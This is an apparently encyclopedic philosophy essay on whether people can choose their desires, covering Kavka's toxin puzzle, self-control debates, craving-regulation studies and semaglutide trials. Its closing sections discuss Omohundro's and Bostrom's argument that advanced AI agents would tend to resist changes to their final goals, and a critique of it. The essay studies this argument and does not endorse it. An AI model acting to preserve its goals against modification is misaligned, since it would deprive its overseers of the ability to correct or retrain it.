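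Even so, the contrast suggests a way to tell whether Joe has a new desire or has only made a resolution. Suppose Martha's cousins turn up to help on the morning of her harvest, so she no longer needs Joe. If he wanted to return her help for its own sake, he should be disappointed. If he had merely resolved to help her, he would probably be relieved. I suspect many people who conscientiously return favours would be relieved, and in those cases they don't seem to have acquired an intrinsic desire to help.

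A resolution is less likely to win Ida the million dollars. The person who resolves to work this evening has already judged that working would be better, and her resolution protects that judgement from temptation. Ida has never judged that drinking the toxin would be better than not drinking it, only that it would be good to intend to drink it, so her reluctance tomorrow will be consistent with what she thinks tonight. Holton gives the example of someone who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and after one day is far thirstier than he expected. Keeping such a resolution would be stubborn rather than strong-willed. Much the same seems true of Ida if she drinks the toxin when the money is already in the bank. Joe's case is less clear, because he does think the exchange of help is worth making, although he would be happy to get out of his half of it.

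### The man who would drink it anyway

Mele looks for someone who could win the money without any reason to drink. His candidate is Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal toxin that comes near him, whether he means to or not. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reflects that he is going to drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to and be paid for it. Drinking intentionally will gain him nothing tomorrow, but he will also have no reason to abandon the intention, since he would get ill anyway.

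According to Rudy-Hiller, Mele concludes that Ted can form the intention, and that Kavka was therefore wrong to think that intending to do something requires a reason to do it. On Mele's view, it requires instead that one not be convinced that one won't even try, as Ida is but Ted is not. Rudy-Hiller agrees about Ted but thinks there is a more fundamental explanation. He holds that a person can't intend to do something if she believes that she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. Ted expects to have such a motive even though nothing will justify his drinking.

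Rudy-Hiller points out that Ted has no intrinsic desire to drink the toxin. So if Ted can win the money, someone can form the intention to drink without a new intrinsic desire. But Ida can't use Ted's method, because no evil genius is looking after her. On both accounts, a new desire to drink would remove her obstacle, since it would give her a motive and she would expect to try. Neither account implies that she could produce that desire by deciding to.

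### A useful power

Shemmer regards his solution to the farmers' dilemma as an argument for desiring at will. One way to develop the argument starts from the fact that people often return help when they could get away with not returning it, and don't seem irrational for doing so. If instrumentalism is true, they must want to return it, and perhaps some of them gave themselves this desire in order to get the help.

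But most people in Joe's position would not need a new desire, because they already like their neighbours or care about fairness, and they expect to need help again next year. The story of the farmers excludes these motives in order to create the dilemma. Without them, it is far from obvious that people would return the help. To support Shemmer, we would need a case in which someone lacked such motives and acquired one simply by deciding to.

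The toxin puzzle seems to be evidence that people cannot desire at will. Rudy-Hiller reports that philosophers widely, though not universally, agree that an ordinary person could not form the intention to drink the toxin just by making a decision. Yet if Ida could desire at will, she could easily form it by making herself want to drink the toxin slightly more than she wants to avoid a day in bed. Most people who imagine themselves in her place have no idea how to do this.

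Shemmer's suggestion that rationality limits our use of the power to desire at will would explain why people don't give themselves pointless desires. It can't explain why Ida would fail, because it would be rational for her to acquire a pointless desire in exchange for a million dollars. A defender might say that the power extends only to things that already have some appeal, so that Joe could use it but Ida could not. But then Joe may just be dwelling on the merits of helping Martha, and few philosophers doubt that he can do that. Or the defender might say that nobody has ever received the billionaire's offer, so we shouldn't trust our guesses about what we could do by midnight. This is a reasonable doubt about the evidence against the power, but it isn't evidence that people have the power.

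The two puzzles show that desiring at will would be useful to people whose desires others could recognise. But an ability's usefulness is a poor reason to think that anyone has it, since insomniacs can't fall asleep at will, however useful that would be to them. People may also need to desire at will less than the farmers' story suggests. If Joe were an ordinary man, he would probably feel grateful when he saw Martha working in his field, and he might well want to help her next week without deciding to want to.

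## How far can people change a desire they already have?

People who try to change what they want are often trying to want something less. A smoker who has decided to quit, for example, would like to lose her desire for cigarettes or at least weaken it. On the standard account, desires and beliefs cause intentional actions, so it is hard to see what could move her to weaken that desire while it is her strongest, even though weakening a desire may look easier than forming a new one from nothing.

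### The strongest-desire puzzle

*How is Willpower Possible?* (Sripada, 2012) states the principle behind this puzzle, which is known as the Law of Desire. If a person most wants to do something and believes she is free to do it, she will do it, provided she does anything intentionally at all. Sripada applies this to Sally, who is on a diet and out with friends when the dessert cart arrives. If she most wants the key lime pie, she will eat it without trying to resist, and if she most wants to keep to her diet, she will do so without needing to resist. Willpower therefore seems either impossible or unnecessary.

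The puzzle arises only when someone tries to control a desire that is active at the time. There would be no puzzle if Sally had chosen a restaurant without desserts that morning, when her diet mattered most to her.

Smith and Kennett (1997), in *Synchronic Self-Control is Always Non-Actional*, accept the principle and conclude that self-control at the moment of temptation is never an action. In their example, Frog and Toad are eating cookies. They care more about their health than about immediate pleasure, but the sight and smell of fresh cookies are so vivid that, for now, they most want to eat. It would be a contradiction for them to want even more to stop themselves. However, it may occur to them that the cookies are lumps of fat, and they may picture the fat curdling in their stomachs. They then find they don't want another cookie. They did not summon these thoughts, which came from their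 nature or from habits they had trained in themselves earlier.

If this is right, Frog and Toad do not intentionally weaken their desire while they are facing the cookies. But if Toad had spent a month teaching himself to think of lard whenever he smelled baking, his desire would then weaken much as he had planned. He would have weakened it intentionally, just as someone who posts a cheque pays her bill intentionally. But he would have done so only through the training, which he did when cookies were not what he most wanted.

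Sripada agrees that habits of this kind explain some self-control, but he doubts they explain all of it. People choose to use willpower, and using it feels like an effort. Frog might tell himself to push the urge out of his mind, which would be an odd command if he couldn't obey it. Gritting one's teeth while waiting for a helpful thought might feel much the same as using willpower, so the feeling of effort doesn't settle the question. But Smith and Kennett still need to explain why resisting temptation feels so different from daydreaming.

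Alfred Mele (1998) maintains that self-control is an action. He defends this view against Smith and Kennett's criticisms and argues that their own solution is problematic. He starts from the premise that people can intentionally do more than one thing at a time. In one example, Ian is watching golf on television, although he thinks he ought to be painting the shed. He most wants to keep watching, but he can still tell himself to get up while he watches. The command works, and he turns off the set and goes outside.

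One objection is that Ian's desire to watch golf should also make him want to keep quiet, because the command could stop him watching. Mele replies that wanting something strongly doesn't always make a person want the means to it just as strongly. Ian's attention is on the golf, not on the advantages of keeping quiet. When the command occurs to him, he may be picturing how surprised his wife will be to see the shed freshly painted. His desire to give the command can therefore be stronger than his desire not to, even though he wants to watch golf more than he wants to paint the shed. If Mele is right, Ian intentionally weakens his desire to watch golf, but not as a basic action, because he does it by talking to himself.

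Sripada objects that Mele's view makes self-control depend on the same narrow attention that leads people into temptation, whereas we usually think people resist temptation by taking more into account. He also thinks Mele leaves out the most impressive cases of self-control. In one example, Mike has been afraid of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. He is at his boss's house for dinner when a large Labrador comes in and paws at his legs. He wants to run more than anything, but he judges that running would cause a scene, so he forces himself to stay on the sofa until his boss takes the dog away. On Mele's view, Mike could command himself to stay only while he was running or starting to run, but Sripada finds it perfectly plausible that Mike never started to run.

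To explain how Mike does this, Sripada divides the mind into two motivational systems. The deliberative system weighs what to do and produces desires to do it, while the emotional system produces desires through states such as fear, hunger and craving. Only the deliberative system can use willpower, and only its desires count for or against using it. Mike's desire to run belongs to the emotional system, so however strong it is, it doesn't count against his using willpower, though it can still make the effort fail. In Sripada's example of such a failure, Jill resists salty snacks every afternoon until a day when she has missed breakfast and lunch, and then gives in.

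Smith and Kennett keep the Law of Desire by denying that self-control is an action, and Mele keeps it by treating self-control as something a person does alongside what she most wants to do. Sripada rejects the law because he thinks a weaker desire can defeat a stronger one. *Is Synchronic Self-Control Possible?* (2020) also describes a mind with several systems, but concludes that nobody can overcome her strongest desire while she has it. Some of this disagreement may depend on what "strongest" means. Mike can't have resisted his strongest desire if that is by definition the one he acts on, but he clearly could have if it is the one that feels most intense.

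Even if Sripada is right about Mike, the example shows control over an action, not over a desire. Mike still wants to run the whole time he is sitting there, just as someone who keeps her hands still despite a bad itch still wants to scratch. Other forms of willpower on Sripada's list do change desires. A man on his way to gamble his wages can think of the casino as a smoky dungeon rather than an exciting place, and he may then want to go less. People can also distance themselves from a desire by observing it as if it were someone else's, which can reduce its force. Distancing is probably the closest of these to weakening a desire as a basic action, since the person need not think about what is good or bad in the thing she wants. But she still has to take up the detached point of view first.

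### Thinking about the consequences

Psychologists have tested the gambler's method on smokers. For *Regulation of Craving by Cognitive Strategies in Cigarette Smokers* (2009), Kober, Kross and colleagues showed pictures of cigarettes and food to 20 heavy smokers, 22 light smokers and 20 non-smokers. They asked people to think about either the immediate experience of consuming what they saw or the long-term consequences of consuming it repeatedly, and then to rate their desire for it on a five-point scale. Smokers reported less craving when they thought about the long-term consequences.

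*Prefrontal–striatal pathway underlies cognitive regulation of craving* (Kober, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues, 2010) describes a study that used this task with smokers in a brain scanner. According to Live Science's *Smokers' Brains Can Control Cravings*, the 21 smokers reduced their cravings for both cigarettes and food by about a third. Activity rose in parts of the prefrontal cortex involved in controlling emotion and fell in the ventral striatum, which is active when people crave a drug. Kevin Ochsner, one of the researchers, thought the results suggested that smokers who fail to quit are able to control their cravings but lack either a strong enough motive or an effective strategy.

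*Regulation of Craving* (Nickel‐Grenke, Wüllhorst and colleagues, 2026), a replication, gives a more exact idea of the size of the effect. The researchers tested 68 men who smoked at least eight cigarettes a day, after asking them to go without cigarettes and food for three hours. To cause stress, they had about half the men hold a hand and forearm in icy water for three minutes, in front of a camera that the men believed was recording them. The rest used warm water and had no camera. Each man then saw 100 pictures. Among the 35 men in the warm-water group, craving was much lower when they thought about long-term harm than when they thought about short-term pleasure. The average difference was 1.71 times its standard deviation across the men, so it was fairly consistent between them. The researchers had expected stress to make craving harder to control, but found no difference between the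 groups.

Because this experiment had no neutral condition, in which the men just looked at the pictures, it doesn't show how far thoughts of illness lowered their craving and how far thoughts of pleasure raised it. The ratings may also be biased, since a man who has just been told to think about lung cancer can guess which answer the experimenter expects. The men's brain activity changed along with their ratings, which makes it less likely that they were only pretending, but thinking about cancer and thinking about pleasure would probably produce different brain activity even if their craving hadn't changed.

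In these experiments, the men's momentary urges changed. Each rating covered only the few seconds a man spent looking at a picture, and he could report little craving then and still light a cigarette as soon as he left the building. It is also unclear how much of a smoker's desire for cigarettes is intrinsic. Nickel‐Grenke and colleagues cite evidence that daily smokers smoke mainly to reduce their craving, which accounts for 63% of the times they smoke. At those times, smoking is at least partly a means of ending an unpleasant state.

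The smokers intentionally thought about the consequences, as the experimenter had asked. Whether they also weakened their craving intentionally depends on their aim. A smoker who guessed the purpose of the exercise and wanted it to work weakened his craving intentionally, but one who was merely following instructions may not have. Weakening the craving wasn't a basic action in either case, because the smoker did it by thinking about the consequences. It probably wasn't value-independent either, since the thoughts were meant to make smoking seem less attractive. In Alston's terms, the smokers had something like immediate but non-basic control over an urge.

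These experiments also don't solve the strongest-desire puzzle. Nobody can smoke in a brain scanner, so a participant who wanted a cigarette more than anything else would not have believed she was free to have one, and her craving gave her no reason to ignore the experimenter's instructions. To test the competing theories, researchers would need to offer people a cigarette and see whether those who wanted to smoke it more than anything else could talk themselves out of wanting it.

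### Does the change last?

Thinking about the harm a desired thing causes may weaken the desire even after a person stops making the effort. *Immediate and lasting effects of different regulation of craving strategies* (2023) reports an experiment in which 62 smokers looked at pictures related to smoking while they thought about long-term harm, thought about short-term pleasure, or did arithmetic to distract themselves. Arithmetic and thoughts of harm reduced craving about equally at the time. After a break, the smokers saw the pictures again without instructions, and only the pictures they had connected with long-term harm still produced less craving. This effect lasted at least for the length of a laboratory session. Perhaps thinking about harm changed how the smokers saw those pictures, while arithmetic taught them nothing about smoking.

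*Randomized Trial of Mindfulness- and Reappraisal-Based Regulation of Craving Training* (Roos, Harp and colleagues, 2023) tested whether practice had a longer-lasting effect. The researchers randomly assigned 92 nicotine-dependent daily smokers to three groups. One group used a computer program to practise accepting their cravings without fighting them, another practised thinking about smoking differently (reappraisal), and the third received no training. During the first four weeks, both trained groups cut their smoking more than the untrained group did. The effect was large for acceptance (1.08 standard deviations) and somewhat smaller for reappraisal (0.69). Both kinds of training also reduced the craving that pictures of smoking produced.

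Over the next twelve weeks, the people who had practised reappraisal began to smoke more again. By week 16, only the acceptance group had clearly cut down more than the untrained group, although a direct comparison of the two trained groups found no difference. Few people in any group quit. A lasting fall in how strongly a person reacts to cigarettes is better evidence of a weaker standing desire than a low rating for one picture. But some people may have smoked less only because they had become better at sitting still, like Mike, while wanting to smoke as much as before.

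The smokers who joined the trial to crave cigarettes less, and succeeded, changed their desire intentionally. They did it through weeks of practice, so it was not a basic action. But such efforts probably don't succeed often enough to give smokers long-range control, in Alston's sense, over whether they have the desire at all. *Cue labeling reduces cigarette craving and associated neural activity* reports that about half of American adults who smoke try to quit each year, but fewer than 10% stay off cigarettes for six months or longer, and that craving is one obstacle to quitting. It adds that strategies such as reappraisal usually take training and mental effort, which may be harder during nicotine withdrawal, and proposes the simpler method of putting the cue into words.

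### Learning to like something

Ida wants to gain a desire, and she can learn little about how to do that from experiments on craving. Psychologists have studied two simple ways of making people like something unfamiliar, such as a symbol or a flavour. They present it either repeatedly or together with something people already enjoy. In both cases, people tend to rate it more highly afterwards. Ida could try these methods on herself by playing recordings of birdsong while she ate a good breakfast.

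However, people can come to like a thing more without wanting it. Someone may rate a tune more highly after ten hearings and never choose to play it. Participants in these experiments are also typically not trying to change their tastes, and may not know that the experimenter is studying such changes. If Ida used the methods on purpose and came to love birdsong, she would have changed intentionally but not directly. Pairing resembles the way Schroeder and Arpaly think infants acquire intrinsic desires, but a higher rating at the end of a session doesn't show that an adult has acquired one.

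In at least one experiment, training people to hold back a response to food had weak effects on how much they wanted food. *Virtual reality-based inhibition training influences food-related responses* compared about 120 people who had either this training or a neutral version of it, and asked them before and after how much they craved various foods. Cravings for high-calorie food, which most dieters would like to lose, did not change. The average craving for low-calorie food rose from 12.4 to 16.5 in the inhibition training group and fell from 15.9 to 12.5 in the other group. For comparison, the average for high-calorie food was about 37. The test for whether training affected the two kinds of food differently just missed statistical significance, so the rise may be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is small, and the researchers measured it soon after the training.

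### A drug that weakens a desire

Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, may be the closest thing to the pill that Millgram and Shemmer discuss. It imitates a hormone that reduces appetite. Some patients taking drugs of this type to lose weight noticed that they had also lost interest in alcohol, and researchers then began randomised trials in people with alcohol use disorder.

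In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues gave low weekly doses of semaglutide to half of 48 adults. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) announced the results of a Colorado trial of an oral version. HealthDay's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists May Be Treatment for Alcohol Use Disorder* (2026) reported a Copenhagen trial in which Mette Kruse Klausen and colleagues tested a higher dose on people who also had obesity. All three trials compared the drug with a placebo.

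| Trial | Participants | Length | Craving | Drinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendershot and colleagues | 48 adults who were not seeking treatment | 9 weeks | Lower than with placebo | Fewer drinks on drinking days, but no fewer drinking days |
| CU Anschutz | 50 adults who were seeking treatment | 8 weeks | Lower from day to day | Fewer heavy drinking days |
| Copenhagen trial, in HealthDay | 108 adults who were seeking treatment | 26 weeks | No figures given | Heavy drinking days down 41.1 percentage points, against 26.4 with placebo |

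In Hendershot and colleagues' trial, people rated their craving on a weekly questionnaire scored from 0 to 30, and the average at the start was 12. Semaglutide reduced craving moderately compared with placebo, but the trial was small, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large. Craving was one of the outcomes the researchers examined to generate ideas for later trials rather than to test a hypothesis.

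The researchers also invited people to a laboratory before and after treatment and offered them their favourite drink. They could earn money by delaying the first sip for up to 50 minutes, and could then drink as they liked for two hours. Among the 25 people with complete data, those on semaglutide drank less. But the drug did not affect whether people drank at all or how long they waited. Together with the unchanged number of drinking days, this suggests that semaglutide did more to make people want to stop drinking sooner than to reduce their desire to start.

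The Colorado evidence on craving is mixed. CU Anschutz reported lower craving in daily life, but not all the laboratory measures changed. Hedrih (2026), in *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink*, describes what appears to be the same trial. He reports that it missed its main target and that the drug did not eliminate craving in the laboratory. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, a critical review, lists craving among the primary outcomes of what is probably this trial too, though it gives the size as 135 people and the length as 24 weeks. HealthDay's *Ozempic Can Curb Cravings in Alcohol Use Disorder, Landmark Trial Finds* (2026), on the Copenhagen trial, mentions craving in its headline, but its figures are for drinking. Of the 108 people in that trial, 88 completed it. The placebo group also improved greatly, so the drug accounts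 for only part of the fall in heavy drinking.

How the drug works is also uncertain. Manassa Hany, an addiction psychiatrist, told HealthDay that it may reduce the pleasure people get from alcohol, or may make them feel full by slowing stomach emptying. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, an editorial, leaves open whether the benefit comes from changes in the brain's response to reward, from weight loss, or from an aversion caused by the treatment. It adds that an earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, found weaker reactions to alcohol cues but no overall improvement in its main measure of drinking.

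These possibilities matter for the dispute about pills. If semaglutide makes wine less enjoyable, and people want it less for that reason, the change depends on value, as it would if a pill made birdsong delightful to Ida. If people would enjoy wine just as much but want it less, the change may be value-independent. And if the drug only makes them feel sick after two glasses, they may want wine as much as ever but want more to avoid feeling sick. The trials don't distinguish between these cases. They also measured people only during treatment or soon after it, so they don't show whether the change would outlast the drug.

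These results also don't show that people's intrinsic desires changed. Someone may drink to relax, to be sociable or to relieve a craving, and a questionnaire about urges doesn't distinguish these motives from a desire to drink for its own sake. Still, the reduction in weekly craving is better evidence that a standing desire changed than a rating made while looking at one picture, because it reflects how often and how strongly people wanted a drink over many days.

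Hendershot and colleagues excluded anyone who was trying to drink less, so the people in their trial who came to want alcohol less probably did not weaken that desire intentionally, although the researchers hoped it would weaken. Patients in the other two trials were seeking treatment, and some of them presumably wanted to want alcohol less. They didn't know whether they were receiving the drug, but a person can intend something without expecting to succeed, as Sinhababu's basketball player does. If one of these patients got the drug and it worked as she hoped, she weakened her desire intentionally, but not as a basic action, because she did it by taking a drug.

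This would not refute Millgram, because his argument is about acting on a desire one has acquired. Someone who has lost her taste for alcohol has no new desire to act on, and nobody thinks she is crazy for not drinking.

### A drug that adds one

Some drugs seem to add desires. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, which act on the brain's dopamine receptors and help patients move. A minority of these patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, and some become absorbed for hours in a hobby or in sorting household objects. These problems often ease when the doctor lowers the dose or changes the drug, though not always quickly.

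Suppose a man who had never cared for gambling starts taking one of these drugs and soon spends every evening on slot machines. He may want to win money or feel excited, in which case his desire to play is partly instrumental. But some patients sort the same drawer all night and don't seem to be after anything further. They may have acquired an intrinsic desire to sort it, or a compulsion like the urge to touch lamp posts. Theories of desire differ on whether such a patient wants to sort the drawer. He does if wanting to do something is just being disposed to do it. But if it must also seem good to him, he may not want to, because he may find sorting pointless even while doing it.

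In either case, he took the drug to walk more easily, and the new interest was an unwelcome side effect, much as Ida's passion for waders was an effect of the knock on her head. If he had known about the side effect and taken the drug because he wanted a consuming hobby, he might have acquired one intentionally. But he still could not have chosen which interest he would get, or whether he would get one at all.

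### What nobody has tested

Researchers have shown that people can weaken an urge within seconds by choosing what to think about, and that training or a drug can reduce some people's cravings for weeks. In each case the person did something else first, such as picturing a diseased lung, practising at a computer or taking medicine. None of these studies tested whether anyone can weaken or form an intrinsic desire simply by deciding to.

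Experimenters could run such a test by showing two groups of smokers the same pictures and asking only one group to just want a cigarette less, without thinking about its effects or distracting themselves. They could then offer everyone a cigarette, and follow them up for some weeks to see whether their standing desire had changed. If the instructed group wanted cigarettes less, a sceptic like Alston would suspect that they had used some strategy without mentioning it. The experimenters could ask them how they did it, but someone who could desire at will might have no better answer than most people have when asked how they raise an arm.

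## Does wanting something give an agent reason to go on wanting it?

Suppose Ida could change any of her intrinsic desires, such as her love of the piano, just by deciding to. On the standard account, an agent changes a desire intentionally only if something she already wants moves her to. So to predict whether Ida will use her power, we also need to know what her present desires give her reason to do. Joe, the farmer who might have dropped his new desire to help Martha, had a reason to keep it because he wanted to help her. Some philosophers think that intrinsic desires, or final goals, in general give an agent a similar reason to keep them.

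### Reasons to act and reasons to keep wanting

In his 2013 paper, Shemmer argues that any desire that gives a person a reason to act also gives her a reason to keep that desire. He arrives at this view by way of an argument against instrumentalism that Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit each put forward. Dancy's version has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A desire cannot give someone even part of a reason to keep that desire.
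2. A desire that gives no reason to keep it cannot give a reason to do what would satisfy it.
3. So no desire gives a reason to do what would satisfy it.

Ida might have a reason to go on wanting to play the piano that doesn't depend on her desire, such as the beauty of the music. Dancy would say that the beauty also gives her a reason to play, and that her desire adds nothing to that reason. If she has no such reason, he thinks her desire gives her no reason to play either.

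Shemmer accepts the second premise. Suppose Ida's only reason to play tonight is that she wants to, and she has no reason to keep or lose this desire. Then it would not be irrational for her to will the desire away, if she could, and her reason to play would disappear with it. But Shemmer thinks it is irrational to will away a reason one knows about, all else being equal. So if Ida's desire gives her a reason to play, she must also have a reason to keep the desire.

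People sometimes get rid of reasons without being irrational. A man with a mosquito bite has a reason to scratch it, and he would be glad if the itch went away by itself. Shemmer could reply that the man's reason comes from the discomfort, not from his desire to scratch. The man who orders pudding in advance is a harder case, because he has a reason to order it but no reason to protect his appetite. Shemmer's argument is therefore most plausible for desires that, like Joe's, are not conditional in this way.

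Shemmer considers a different counterexample. A teacher wants to show his class how to analyse an argument, and he picks Mill's argument for free speech, although several others would do as well. Once he has picked it, he has a reason to go ahead, but apparently no reason to stay with Mill. Shemmer answers that the teacher's reason to go ahead comes from the trouble of reconsidering, not from the desire itself, so the case doesn't show that a desire can give a reason to act without giving a reason to keep the desire.

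Someone might also say that a desire only gives a person a reason to either treat it as a reason or give it up. She would then have no particular reason to keep it. However, as Shemmer points out, she would have no particular reason to act on it either, because giving it up would do just as well. Instrumentalists usually want to make the stronger claim that Ida's desire to play gives her a reason to sit down at the piano.

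Shemmer disagrees with the first premise. Dancy doesn't argue for it, but Parfit does. He imagines someone who, knowing all the facts, wants to be in pain at some future time. Parfit thinks this desire clearly gives the person no reason to keep it. Shemmer replies that only informed intrinsic desires that the person endorses give reasons. He takes his account of endorsement from Bratman. Roughly, a person endorses a desire if she adopts a policy of treating it as a reason, is prepared to follow that policy, and has no other policy that conflicts with it. Most people have a policy of ignoring passing urges that would hurt them later, so a desire for future pain would give them no reason to do anything. Shemmer suspects that Parfit's intuition comes from thinking about people like this.

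This may explain why Parfit has the intuition, but it doesn't show that the intuition is wrong. If somebody did endorse a desire for future agony, Shemmer would have to say that that person has some reason to keep it, and many people will find that hard to believe. It may seem less strange to those who agree with John Rawls that a person could rationally build his life around counting blades of grass.

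### How much does this commit Ida to?

Shemmer's view does not imply that people should keep all their desires. Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't endorse his craving, so it gives him no reason to keep it. When a desire gives someone a reason to keep it, other reasons can outweigh that one. If Ida's love of the piano were ruining her hands, she might do better to lose it.

The view also gives no one a reason to acquire a desire she lacks. Shemmer needs this distinction between keeping and acquiring a desire because a huge number of desires would give us reasons if we had them, and it is implausible that we have reason to acquire them all. So the desire to watch birds gives Ida no reason to take the pill, but if she wakes up with the desire and endorses it, she then has a reason to keep it.

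This may look too easy, as if Ida could justify a desire merely by having it. Shemmer compares it to a community that admits a new voting member. She will presumably vote to stay, so admitting her also creates some support for keeping her. In his example, a man adopts a child because he endorses his desire to be a father. By acting on the basis of this desire, he gives himself a reason to go on wanting to be a father. Shemmer thinks endorsed desires are part of what makes people who they are, so each gives a person some reason to stay as she is.

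On Thomson's suggestion, a reason for wanting to watch birds would have to support the claim that watching them is desirable. Shemmer answers objections of this kind with a reply he takes from David Sobel. If Ida wants to watch birds, one feature of birdwatching is that she wants to do it, and this feature may help make it desirable for her. Critics will deny that wanting something can make it desirable in this way, but instrumentalists and their opponents already disagree about this, so neither side can use its own view as a premise against the other.

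### Would an artificial agent keep its goals?

Predictions about artificial intelligence often rely on a related argument. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to preserve their own goals unless their designers counteracted this tendency. He called this and other such tendencies "drives", which *Instrumental succession* explains are dispositions, not conscious or psychological mechanisms.

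Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, puts the idea in terms of instrumental reasons. He argues that some things, such as resources and better technology, help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Keeping one's final goals unchanged is on his list, and his argument for it goes roughly as follows:

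1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the future.
2. It is more likely to act in ways that serve this goal later on if it still has the goal then.
3. So it will probably do better at achieving the goal if it keeps it.
4. An agent has an instrumental reason to do what helps it achieve its present goals.
5. So it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to this goal.

For example, suppose Ida wants the marsh to stay wet, and she is the only person who complains when the pumps drain it. If she expected to stop caring about the marsh by spring, she could also expect it to dry out. She would then have a reason to prevent herself from losing the desire, because she wants the marsh to be wet in spring as well as now.

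Bostrom wants to predict what intelligent agents would do, not to justify anyone's desires, as Shemmer does. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent could be highly intelligent in this sense and still have a final goal as odd as counting grains of sand. His argument applies only to final goals, since any sensible agent will change its plans for achieving a goal as it learns more.

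Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping a goal may matter even more than survival. A program that wanted to count sand could let someone delete it if an exact copy carried on counting. Surviving but no longer wanting to count sand would serve its original goal less well.

The second step does not hold for every goal. If Ida wants a letter to reach her sister and has already posted it, the letter will arrive just as soon if she stops caring about it. The same may be true if she has paid someone reliable to look after the marsh. In these cases the argument gives her no reason either to keep the desire or to lose it.

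Bostrom also describes four kinds of situation in which an agent might intentionally change its final goals:

- It might want others to trust it. An agent could adopt the final goal of keeping its agreements and let others verify this, much as Joe would like to do with Martha.
- Others might have preferences about what it wants, and it might change its goals to satisfy or frustrate them.
- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as the goal of being moved by compassion.
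- Part of a goal might take a lot of memory or processing and almost never affect what the agent does. It could then save resources by deleting that part.

People also sometimes change their goals knowingly. In Bostrom's example, someone who doesn't currently like children much decides to have a child, expecting to value the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests she may have a final goal of becoming a person who cares about someone else in this way, or of having the experiences of a parent.

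These cases show that Bostrom's view allows a rational agent to change its final goals sometimes. He is easily misread as denying this, because people who discuss his argument don't always distinguish between three claims. The first is that rationality *requires* an agent to keep its final goals, so that giving one up is always a mistake. The second is only that rationality *favours* keeping them, which means that the agent has a reason to do so that other reasons may outweigh. The third is a prediction that agents of some kind are *likely* to keep their goals. Bostrom's argument supports the second claim, and he bases a prediction on it.

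### Marian's wall

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without making any mistake about means and ends. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality, so they ask when, if ever, an agent that gives up a goal fails to take a means that the goal requires.

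In a simple version of one of their examples, Marian's goal is to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she doesn't press it.

| When | What Marian wants | What she does | Does she neglect a necessary means to an end she has? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day, while painting | The wall to be blue | Paints half of it | No |
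| First evening | The wall to be blue | Leaves the button alone | This is the point in dispute |
| Second day | Something else | Leaves the wall half blue | No, because she no longer has the end |

On the first day, Marian painted as much of the wall as she could. On the second day, she has no more reason to paint it than a neighbour who never cared what colour it was. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she is never means-irrational.

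The obvious reply, which Southan et al. call the delay objection, is that she goes wrong on the first evening. She still wants the wall to be blue, she knows it won't be unless she presses the button, and she doesn't press it. It doesn't matter that the wall is only left unfinished the next day. Similarly, a man who has to catch an early train and doesn't bother to set his alarm makes his mistake when he goes to bed, not when he wakes up and finds that the train has gone.

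They agree that it would normally be irrational for Marian to make sure she lacked the means she would need the next day, for example by leaving her only tin of paint open in the rain. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. If the rain ruins the paint, Marian will wake up with a goal she cannot achieve. If she loses the goal, she will never be in that position, because by the time the wall has been left unfinished, she will no longer have the goal of painting it.

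This answer seems to rest on confusing failure to achieve a goal with failure to take the means to it. The man who doesn't set his alarm is irrational even if his train is late and he catches it, whereas someone who takes every sensible step and misses the train because of a flood is not irrational. So even if Marian never has a goal that she has failed to achieve, she may still have failed to take a necessary means to a goal she had.

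The reason for the exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a father wants his children to have his house after he dies, but never makes a will, and the house goes to someone else. By then he is dead and has no goals, so he never has the goal at a time when he has failed to achieve it. Yet not making a will is a very clear case of neglecting the means to an end. Southan and his co-authors could limit their exception to cases where the missing means is a goal, but they would then need another reason for treating goals differently from other means, such as a will.

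### Intending to paint and wanting it painted

Their conclusion is more plausible if Marian's goal is an intention. Kavka's billionaire case suggested that a person can't intend to do something while planning to abandon the intention. If Marian decides to let her goal lapse, knowing that the wall will then stay half blue, she seems to have already stopped intending to finish it. She would then never have the end while neglecting the means.

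Many philosophers would say that Marian can do this without being incoherent. On what they call the wide-scope view, rationality forbids the combination of intending an end, believing that some means is necessary, and not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to escape this combination: intending the means, dropping the end, or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. A common objection is that giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two. But Marian drops the end, which the objection doesn't single out.

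If Marian's goal is a desire, she can't escape so easily, because planning to lose a desire doesn't end it. She may still want the wall to be blue on the first evening, and if she does, she has some reason to press the button. If pressing it has no downside and none of her other desires count against it, not pressing it seems irrational. But if she would also like to spend the second day with a friend, and keeping her goal would make her feel she has to paint, she might have more reason to let the goal go.

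Bostrom's final goals work as intrinsic desires do in people, so the version with desires is more relevant. It suggests that having a goal gives an agent a reason to keep it, but not that the agent must always keep it, and Bostrom's argument requires only the reason.

Southan and his co-authors also deny that a rational agent will *tend* to preserve its goals because doing so makes it better at achieving them. This stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the claim that preservation isn't required. Suppose two buses go to the station and one is more often on time. Taking the other bus need not be irrational, since it usually gets there too, but we should still expect rational passengers with trains to catch to prefer the more punctual one.

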